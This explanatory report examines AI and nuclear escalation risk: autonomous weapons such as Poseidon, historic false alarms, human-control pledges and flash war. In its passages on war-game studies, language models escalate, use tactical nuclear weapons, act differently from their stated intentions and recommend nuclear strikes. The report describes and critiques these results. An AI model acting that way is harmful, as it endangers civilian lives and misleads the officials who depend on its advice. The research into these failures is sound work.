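Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo about 20 to 24 metres long, powered by a small reactor. Volný's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu*, a Czech news report, gives a claimed range of about 10,000 km and a speed of 100 to 185 km/h. Estimates of the warhead's yield range from 2 to 100 megatons. Experts disagree about whether it could cause the "radioactive tsunami" often attributed to it.

At those speeds a Poseidon fired from its full range would take two to four days to arrive, while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. During those days the war could end, or the warning that led to the launch could turn out to be false. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so calling the torpedo back would be difficult. Scharre's damage potential depends partly on the size of the warhead and the delay before anyone can intervene, and both are very large for the Poseidon.

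News reports call Poseidon autonomous because it has no crew and finds its own way. If people enter a harbour's position before launch, Poseidon does not select its target and is no more an autonomous weapon than a ballistic missile is. But Russian officials have also presented it as a weapon against aircraft carriers, according to a 2021 Chatham House report cited by Asia Times. Because carriers move, a torpedo that had been travelling for a day would have to find the ship itself unless someone could send it an updated position. A Poseidon that could do this would be very close to the nuclear-armed vehicle that NTI wants states to ban.

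Vladimir Putin unveiled the Poseidon torpedo in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that one had run on its own reactor in a test. The submarine *Khabarovsk*, which can carry up to six, first went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to El Español's *El nuevo submarino nuclear de Rusia* (2026). *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reported the next day that it was undergoing trials in the White Sea. It must pass them before joining the fleet as the second Poseidon carrier, after the *Belgorod*. One American naval analyst expects Russia to build 30 of the torpedoes for four submarines.

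According to the Greek site Gazzetta, experts told the British newspaper The Telegraph that Russia was extremely unlikely to use its Poseidon torpedo outside a nuclear war that had already begun. One of them suggested that it could wait at sea for a long time as a second-strike weapon. A waiting torpedo would need either a signal to attack or an instruction to attack if it received no signal. The second option would work like a small version of the Dead Hand system, but with no officers involved in the decision. There is no evidence that Russia has built Poseidon this way, but a state that wanted to be able to retaliate after losing its communications would have a reason to do so.

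### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack. Test data that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system.

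On 3 June 1980 American screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing erratically. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors and again found no sign of an attack. The fault came back three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed chip in a communications computer. The computer constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

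In both cases the sensors were correct despite the faulty display, so people could tell the alarm was false by checking them. The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the satellites themselves were wrong. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, saw the satellite system report one American missile launch and then four more. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

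Soviet radars did not have the range to confirm or rule out an attack for several more minutes. The two countries were also unusually hostile, as the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, because the Soviet Union could then strike back with nearly all its weapons. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had not been certain.

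### How much an alarm proves

A calculation shows why that judgement would be hard to automate. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

That sounds like an excellent system, but nearly all its alarms would be false. Over a million days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 1% of the time. In general, if *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* is the share of attacks that the system detects and *f* is the daily chance of a false alarm, then

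P(attack, given an alarm) = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000. Over a million such days, there would be 990 alarms from real attacks and still about 100 false ones, so about 91% of alarms would be real.

The sensors and the alarm on the screen are the same, but the prior, meaning the chance of an attack before anyone takes the alarm into account, has changed. Software that launched weapons in response to alarms would need the right prior, and it could not learn one from past nuclear missile attacks because there have not been any. Someone would have to estimate the prior by judging how hostile the other government was that week, then enter it into the software.

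If the software set that number at 1 in 1,000 when the true chance was 1 in 100,000, it would report that an alarm was 91% likely to be real, when the correct answer was 9%. A crisis might also make false alarms more common, because both sides move their forces and switch on equipment they rarely use. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the 91% would fall to about 50%.

The formula above treats all alarms alike, but Petrov also had prior expectations about what an attack would look like. Suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with only five missiles, and that half of all false alarms look that small. Even in the crisis, the chance that his alarm was real would then drop from 91% to about 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much one observation about an alarm's pattern can change the estimate.

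A programmer could write Petrov's rule into software, but would have to think of it in advance, and an enemy who learned of it could begin an attack with five missiles. Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness, since some war plans begin with a small strike on the enemy's leaders. His advantage was that he could weigh a situation nobody had prepared him for.

Adding a second sensor helps much more than slightly improving the first. If radar and satellites had the error rates above and failed for unrelated reasons, an alarm from both would be about 99% reliable even in calm times. But failures can share a cause. In 1979, several command centres saw the same attack on their screens because they were all receiving the same false data.

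### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested AI advice mostly by asking language models to play national leaders. In experiments published in 2024, most of the models escalated conflicts between invented countries, and a few used nuclear weapons. The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once.

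The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, shown to them as descriptions without numbers. Payne adapted the ladder from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn.

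| Part of the ladder | Options | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, withdrawal, a symbolic gesture |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | Forces go back to their earlier positions |
| Pressure and conventional war | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, full mobilisation |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Alerts, a demonstration blast, one tactical strike |
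| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Strikes on bases, threats against cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic strikes. Neither side ever chose any of the eight concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it.

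In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold only 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of them. Payne suspects that its training made it reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out. He acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he cannot separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

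The 95% figure that most alarmed readers was for nuclear use, but the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower. Payne counts any choice valued at 450 or more as tactical use, and two of the options above that line, at 850 and 950, are threats. A model that jumped straight to one of them could count as having used a weapon without firing it. The 95% in the title of King's College London's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is a separate figure for signalling, which includes alerts and warnings.

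The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory option usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. In one scenario the briefing told each leader that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that struck first was following its instructions.

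Once a model chose any nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that a random accident in the game would raise its choice by one to three steps, and accidents could never lower it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, counts 46 such accidents. They produced two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a limited nuclear campaign in the other. Payne discloses this, but he also describes GPT as "willing" to reach the top of the escalation ladder, which those two games do not show.

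Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept the study as evidence about language models but reject it as evidence about how people would behave in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to maintain deterrence. Officials express their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data.

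#### Newer tests

No one has published an exact replication with newer models, but two studies from August 2026 show how much the set-up matters. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, with no opponent and nothing to win. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

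*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested language models in a game in which launching nuclear weapons always wins. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round, against an enemy that cannot retaliate. The prompt does not mention civilians or morality. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83% of runs under every condition, even when their side was already winning comfortably.

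All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the questions from Jensen and colleagues, but it launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. In Payne's games, whether it used nuclear weapons depended on the scenario. Asking how willing this model is to use them makes little sense without saying what the rules reward. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a NATO exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia with a built-in penalty for escalation. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat, and some of the experts found it too rational to portray the Kremlin convincingly.

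Small changes to the prompt can matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's runs when it was already winning and the prompt was in English, and in none when the prompt was in Japanese. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked such a model only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

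This instability is the finding most directly relevant to real command systems, but the games have little in common with those systems. They leave out the officers who pass on and authenticate orders, and nobody has measured whether a president would follow the model's advice. In Payne's first-strike scenario, the leader is also told that the evidence of an imminent attack is credible, so the scenario doesn't test whether to believe the warning, which was the question Petrov faced.

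### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects these statements.

| State | What it has said | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases (reaffirmed May 2026) | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
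| United Kingdom | "Human political control" at all times (2022), and a joint paper with the US and France | The weapons themselves, and actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions |
| France | The same joint paper (2022), noted again in 2026 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" (2026) | The nuclear field in general |
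| China | Human control, in a joint statement with the US (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Human control (February 2026) | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| North Korea, Israel | No pledge listed | – |

At a meeting in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a useful sign that two rivals could agree on the principle, but it did not explain what control meant. A Chinese white paper a year later did not withdraw the statement, though it referred only to human control over "relevant weapons systems". Saalman reads this as a return to a vaguer position that no longer mentions nuclear weapons explicitly.

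The American, British and French wording is the broadest because it covers both the decision and the information that leads to it. A pledge limited to the decision would not prevent the problem Kimball raises, in which a president approves a launch because of a computer's mistaken warning. The broader wording involves people earlier in the process but sets no standard for how much they must check for themselves, so an officer who passes on a computer's conclusion would still count as involved in informing the president.

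Perimeter as Yarynich described it would satisfy most of these pledges, because people in the bunker made the final choice. Poseidon could also satisfy them if a person ordered its launch, whatever it did over the following days. The pledges mainly rule out a machine that starts a nuclear war entirely by itself, and no state is known to have built one.

Governments have not agreed on definitions either. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice. Russia has objected to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Russia has a point that the terms are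 vague, but the obvious remedy would be to agree on a definition.

### The case for automation

The false alarms can also support an argument for more automation. In 1979 and 1980, American computers displayed attacks that no sensor had detected. A simple program that compared the display with the sensors could have found the contradiction in seconds, before any plane took off. Some Chinese researchers make this argument more broadly. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report suggesting that AI could give leaders more credible information when they distrust each other and have to guess at each other's intentions.

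*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), published in *Texas National Security Review*, makes a similar but more cautious case. It argues that AI could help with planning, predicting when equipment will need repair, and keeping weapons safe and secure, as long as people retain judgement over critical decisions. Most critics of automated launch could accept these uses.

Better warning would help only a limited amount. In the calm-day calculation, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to just 9%. Software that learns from examples also has no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so its developers would have to rely on simulations. It might handle the false alarms they had imagined but fail on an unforeseen one, such as a strange reflection from a cloud.

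Rendall and colleagues grant that delegation to AI could make decisions more rational, since a machine does not panic or get tired. But they warn that it could miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy might manipulate it. The forum post on Payne's study proposes a more limited role, in which software could stop a nuclear launch but never start one. That would avoid the worst kind of error. However, a nuclear state would worry that a fault or a hacker could trigger the veto and disarm it, so it seems unlikely to agree.

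A more serious argument for automation is that it would guarantee retaliation. A president who fears that an attack will destroy the country's missiles or kill everyone with authority to fire them has a reason to launch as soon as an alarm sounds. If retaliation is certain, the president can wait to see whether the attack is real. Perimeter may have reduced the danger of a launch on a false alarm in this way. Automation might also strengthen deterrence, because an enemy could not hope that a survivor would decide against firing back. Payne cites recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest automated threats may be more credible for this reason.

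Deterrence works only if the enemy knows about the system, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so Perimeter's main benefit was probably to reassure Soviet leaders. A country can also make retaliation likely without giving the choice to a machine. Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea, and the submarine's safe holds a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed.

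That option is much less available to a country without submarines that can stay hidden. Rendall and colleagues expect automated launch to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea is the obvious candidate. It has made no pledge on human control, and under a 2022 law, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether a computer or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

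## Whether conventional autonomous weapons could set off a wider or nuclear war

A war could turn nuclear even if humans gave every launch order. Conventional drones might threaten a country's nuclear forces so seriously that its leaders chose to use those forces before losing them. Rival autonomous weapons might also start shooting at each other and turn a standoff into a war before anyone could stop them.

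Conventional autonomous weapons could set off a wider or nuclear war even if neither side wants one. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish deliberate escalation from two unintended kinds. Escalation is inadvertent when a state means to attack but unknowingly crosses a line its rival has drawn. This could happen if it bombs a radar that turns out to serve a nuclear force. Escalation is accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. A malfunctioning drone could also cause it.

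### How drones could threaten nuclear forces

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by making sure some of its weapons would survive one. Submarines hide underwater, trucks carry missiles along roads and through forests, and bombers can take off when an alarm sounds. Radars help raise that alarm, and command posts pass on the order to retaliate. An attacker who could find or disable enough of these might hope to escape retaliation. Such attacks, which strategists call "counterforce", do not require nuclear warheads.

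To destroy a missile on a truck, an attacker has to spot it, tell it apart from a decoy, follow it and hit it before it disappears again. Autonomy could help at several of these steps. A satellite may pass over a forest in minutes, but drones could search it for hours. If the defender jammed their radio links, autonomous drones could still recognise the truck and attack it. Underwater drones could listen for submarines near a naval base and then try to follow them.

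Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, suggest that swarms of small drones might disarm an enemy without destroying its missiles, by attacking antennas, sensors and air intakes. They accept that an attacker might have little confidence in this method, but they think the mere possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous and less trusting.

An attacker may hit nuclear forces without aiming at them, because armed forces often use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional war. Specialists call this entanglement. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the examples of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher, which can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A drone that destroys an Iskander to protect a nearby town may also destroy part of Russia's nuclear force.

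Burgess Laird sets out a larger scenario in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Around 2030, Russia has invaded part of the Baltic region. To help drive the invaders out, NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a piece of Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russian leaders could see this as the start of a campaign against the networks their nuclear forces rely on, and might then feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could. Laird notes that Russia already sees American precision weapons as this kind of threat, so autonomous weapons would add to an existing fear.

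### When striking first looks worthwhile

A simple calculation shows why vulnerable forces are dangerous. Suppose a leader believes that an enemy attack is coming with probability *p*. If the leader strikes first and no attack was coming, the country has started a needless war, which costs *C*. If the leader waits and the attack does come, the country loses *L* more than it would have lost by striking first. Striking first has the lower expected cost when

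*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The table sets the cost of a needless war at 9 and varies the extra loss from waiting.

| Extra loss from waiting (*L*) | Strike first only if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 25% |

Raising *L* from 1 to 9 lowers how sure the leader must be before striking from 90% to 50%. This happens only because the penalty for waiting has grown. The leader is no more aggressive than before, and a needless war would be just as terrible.

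That penalty is small when both sides have nuclear forces that can survive an attack. A country whose submarines are safe can wait, because it could still retaliate after being attacked. It also gains little by striking first, because the enemy could retaliate from its own submarines. If drones became able to find submarines and mobile missiles, both reasons to wait would weaken.

The estimate of *p* could rise at the same time, because each leader knows that the other's penalty for waiting has also grown and so has more reason to expect an attack. A leader who puts the chance at 40% would wait under any of the first three rows of the table. If worry about the enemy's fears raised that estimate to 55%, the same leader would strike under the third. Laird thinks fast weapons add to this pressure, because a state that expects a sudden and powerful attack has less time to find out whether one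 is coming.

Leaders do not have reliable numbers for any of the quantities in this formula. It also leaves out choices other than striking or waiting, such as sending submarines to sea, scattering missiles or telephoning the enemy. Some of these steps bring their own dangers. For example, moving missiles out of their bases can look like preparation for an attack.

Nuclear war would also be so destructive that striking first might barely reduce the loss. If *C* is 9 and *L* is only 0.1, the leader should be about 99% sure before attacking. This is probably a large part of why nobody has launched a first strike in past crises.

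But the decision depends on what leaders believe about *L*, and they may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues report a disagreement over whether advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues argue that even if he is right, a government that wrongly fears being disarmed could be quick to fire in a crisis.

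### Attacks on nuclear-related targets in 2024 and 2025

Drones have already attacked parts of a nuclear force, though people seem to have chosen the targets.

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked radars that would warn Russia of incoming nuclear missiles, at Armavir in south-western Russia and near Orsk, close to the Kazakh border. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports damage to at least one antenna. A satellite image from 23 May shows debris at Armavir, and The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* calls the attack apparently the first of its kind. American officials told Ukraine they worried that Russia might misread the strikes as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

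James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, thought Ukraine had little to gain from taking this risk. Ukraine may have hoped to make it harder for Russia to detect missiles fired at Crimea. But Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, points out that Ukraine's American-made ATACMS missiles had been getting through while the Armavir radar was working. The radar at Orsk was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine.

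Early-warning radars are enormous and don't move, so a drone needs only their coordinates to find them. Published accounts don't indicate that software selected the radars as targets. Chernavskikh and Palayer include the radar strikes among attacks by "AI-enabled" drones, but software can help a drone navigate without making it an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

The attack on Russia's bombers was much larger. Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia over 18 months, according to American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025). According to CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, trucks carried the drones close to five airbases, and on 1 June 2025 remote signals opened the roofs of the cabins that hid them. The drones came out so near the bases that Russian air defences had almost no time to react.

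Ukrainian and American estimates of the damage differ. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* gives the Ukrainian figures of 41 aircraft hit and at least 13 destroyed. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy claimed the operation had damaged or destroyed 34% of Russia's bombers able to carry strategic cruise missiles. American officials estimated the drones had hit 20 aircraft and destroyed 10, according to the reference page *Ukrainian Operation Spider's Web*. The page also reports that the attack on one of the five bases failed because the truck caught fire before the launch.

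People flew these drones from miles away. ArduPilot, an autopilot program popular with hobbyists, kept a drone on its path if the pilot briefly lost the signal. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) also cites reports that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to aim at their weak spots. Such software could have guided a drone during its final approach without choosing which aircraft to attack. CFR's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* (2025) cautions that much about the operation remains unknown, but on the available evidence, these were not autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the drones coordinated with one another, so the headlines that called them a swarm used the word loosely.

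The third case rests on a brief claim by Kimball (2026). In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, he warns that autonomous weapons with AI-assisted targeting plans could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He adds that India launched "such an attack" during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he names neither the weapon nor the target. India did use loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences in that war. It also struck an airbase in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but press accounts attribute the airbase strikes mainly to missiles. Kimball may have other information, but his sentence alone is weak evidence that an autonomous weapon has attacked a nuclear target.

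#### What the lack of nuclear retaliation means

None of these attacks led to nuclear use, which is evidence against the simplest fear, that any attack on a nuclear force will bring a nuclear reply. When Ukraine hit the radars, Russia's published policy already listed attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Russia revised the policy to explicitly include drones among the air attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Seven months later Ukraine destroyed bombers with drones, and Russia still did not use a nuclear weapon, so its real threshold seems to be higher than its published one.

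But a few attacks without nuclear use cannot show that the risk is small. The two radars, the bombers and the Indian strike count as four separate attacks. If each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of them did. It would take about 300 such attacks without a nuclear response to make even a 1% risk per attack look unlikely. Aguirre's calculation about the lives saved by machines depended on far smaller risks than that, which this record is too short to detect.

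Acton similarly told Angry Planet at the time, in *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia's War on Ukraine*, that the Armavir strike probably would not cause a nuclear war or any further escalation. But in his article for the Carnegie Endowment, he warned against treating an uneventful outcome as proof of safety, because the consequences of being wrong would be so severe.

The circumstances also favoured restraint. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed its attack on the radars with a nuclear strike. Russia still had missiles in silos and submarines at sea, so it lost little by waiting. If American drones had damaged the same radars during a war between Russia and NATO, Russian leaders would have had much more reason to fear that nuclear missiles were coming next.

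### How exposed nuclear forces are

The strongest reply to all this is that the most important nuclear weapons, especially those on submarines, are very hard to find. Suppose an underwater drone can hear a submarine up to 10 km away and travels at 5 km/h. It searches a strip 20 km wide, covering 2,400 square kilometres a day. A thousand of these drones would need just over four days to search 10 million square kilometres, about a tenth of the Atlantic. In that time, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could travel 1,000 km, perhaps into water the drones had already searched. If the drones could hear a quieter submarine only from 1 km away, the search would take ten times as long.

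A drone that found the submarine would also have to report it or keep up with it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explored long-range underwater drones in a two-day war game set around Taiwan. It notes that they are much slower than aerial drones, cover less area and have limited communications. Drones in an aerial swarm can share what they see almost instantly by radio, which hardly works under water.

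An attacker could wait outside the enemy's ports instead of searching the open ocean, and a country with one submarine base and a few submarines would be easier to watch. But a slow drone that detected a submarine leaving port could not follow it for long, so several drones would have to track it in turn.

A small drone carrying a few hundred grams of explosive cannot break through the thick concrete of a missile silo. It might destroy a missile truck, but the truck can move at night, shelter in a tunnel or travel among decoys. Aircraft can spread out across more airfields, so an attacker would have to find and reach each group separately. Early-warning radars are much harder to protect because they are too big to hide and need a clear view of the sky.

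Ukraine hit two of the most exposed parts of Russia's nuclear force, its radars and its parked bombers. Damage to bombers reduces a country's ability to retaliate, but much of that ability remains in missiles in silos and at sea. If radars are damaged, those missiles are still intact, but leaders have less time to decide whether to launch them. The lost time matters most for Russia and the United States, which keep some weapons ready to fire within minutes on warning of an attack. China and India have traditionally stored many of their warheads away from the launchers, so they would need longer to respond.

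Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied nuclear arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term. An attacker would have to destroy silos, submarines and several airbases at nearly the same time, and even with AI it would still need enough weapons to do so. They worry more about smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. A country with 20 mobile launchers could lose most of its deterrent to an attack that would barely weaken Russia's. Such a country might respond to this risk by hiding its launchers better, building more of them or giving local officers permission to fire. The last option would protect its ability to retaliate but make unauthorised use more likely.

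### Flash war

Autonomous weapons could also start a war without approaching a nuclear base. Scharre calls this a "flash war", in which exchanges between machines escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. He used the term in Foreign Policy (2018) and raised the same worry in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Similarly, CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars speak of a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans of "hyperwar", when combat becomes too fast for human control.

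Altmann and Sauer describe how it might begin. Two countries expect war, and their swarms are patrolling close to each other. The sequence could run like this:

1. Each country lets its swarm defend itself without asking, because a swarm that waits for permission may not survive.
2. A sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, or one drone malfunctions and swerves towards the other side.
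3. Its opponents fire within a fraction of a second.
4. The first swarm detects an attack, which is now real, and fires back.
5. Commanders hear that fighting has begun but do not know who started it or why.

In 1983, sunlight caused a false alarm in the Soviet missile-warning system, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had several minutes to think about it. Altmann and Sauer argue that rival countries could not test how their swarms would interact, because neither would share its software with the other. Each side can test its weapons only against a guess about how the enemy's will behave.

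Two programs can react badly to each other even when neither is harmful by itself. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon used software to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. One program kept its price slightly below the competitor's, while the other charged about 27% more than the first. Together they raised the price by about a quarter each round, until the book cost $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually noticed the price, and nobody bought the book.

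Military exchanges could grow in the same way. Suppose country A's weapons respond to each attack with *a* times as much force, and country B's weapons respond with *b* times as much. The fighting grows if *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and dies down if it is less than 1. If both are 1.1, the force used grows by 21% in each full round and is almost seven times as great after ten rounds. If B's weapons responded with only 80% of the force they received, the product would be 0.88 and the fighting would die down.

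Human armies also retaliate harder than they were hit, so this kind of escalation can happen without fast machines. Speed removes the time in which someone could change the rule for retaliating. If each round of retaliation takes a day, two governments have more than a week to negotiate before the tenth round ends, but if each takes a second, they have only ten seconds, which is too short to negotiate.

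Laird adds that autonomous weapons may fail to recognize an attempt to de-escalate. A government that wants to calm a war may reduce its attacks and hope the enemy notices. Weapons programmed to take every tactical advantage could respond to the lull by advancing. They could also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation to attack. People misread such signals too, but they can ask what a lull means before acting on it.

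#### The 2010 stock-market crash

Scharre's main comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% within minutes. American regulators traced the start of the crash to a program selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the market. The program sold without regard to price or time and finished in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken hours.

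High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. As prices fell, other traders withdrew, which left fewer buyers and pushed prices down further. The exchange's system then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices began to recover and regained most of the loss within about half an hour.

Scharre notes that other researchers dispute the regulators' account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and an official said his conduct had helped create the conditions for the crash. Most analyses agree that automated trading made the fall worse. If the trader deliberately exploited the programs' predictable reactions, the crash is more comparable to war, where an enemy would have strong reason to exploit the predictable reactions of autonomous weapons.

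Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody has the power to impose a pause on two armies at war. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators strengthened the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, and more than 1,000 of these halts took place on one day in August 2015. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the trades made at absurd prices in the 2010 crash, whereas nobody can cancel a missile strike after it has killed people. Each army could build limits into its own weapons, but it would have to accept that the enemy's might keep firing.

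The comparison also exaggerates the danger in one respect. A trade takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, so programs can make thousands before anyone notices. Drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with Scharre, he thinks logistics hold back physical war, while cyberwar already moves at machine speed. A flash war between swarms might therefore end in minutes with the swarms destroying each other, leaving governments to decide what to do next.

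A flash war would therefore lead more directly to a conventional war than to a nuclear one. People would still have to order the use of nuclear weapons, unless a state had automated that decision too. But they might have to decide after losing ships or aircraft in a battle that nobody had planned. If autonomous weapons had also hit early-warning radars or missile launchers, the people deciding would fear losing their nuclear force from the start.

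Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to wars in which both sides have autonomous weapons. If only one side has autonomous swarms, they cannot get into a loop of reactions with rival machines, though they can still make mistakes. No flash war has happened yet. Armies have used automatic defences for decades without one, but those systems mostly respond to incoming missiles and have seldom faced another automatic system that could shoot back.

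### A war game with thinking machines

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a war game with human players, set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the players' moves.

China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The American side used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but this had limited effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China watched but took no action.

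In the wargame, the escalation began when China's AI recommended blockading a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The American players did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines. China shot down uncrewed aircraft, perhaps expecting a mild response because nobody had died.

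Instead, Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a large missile attack on the fleets around the islands. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

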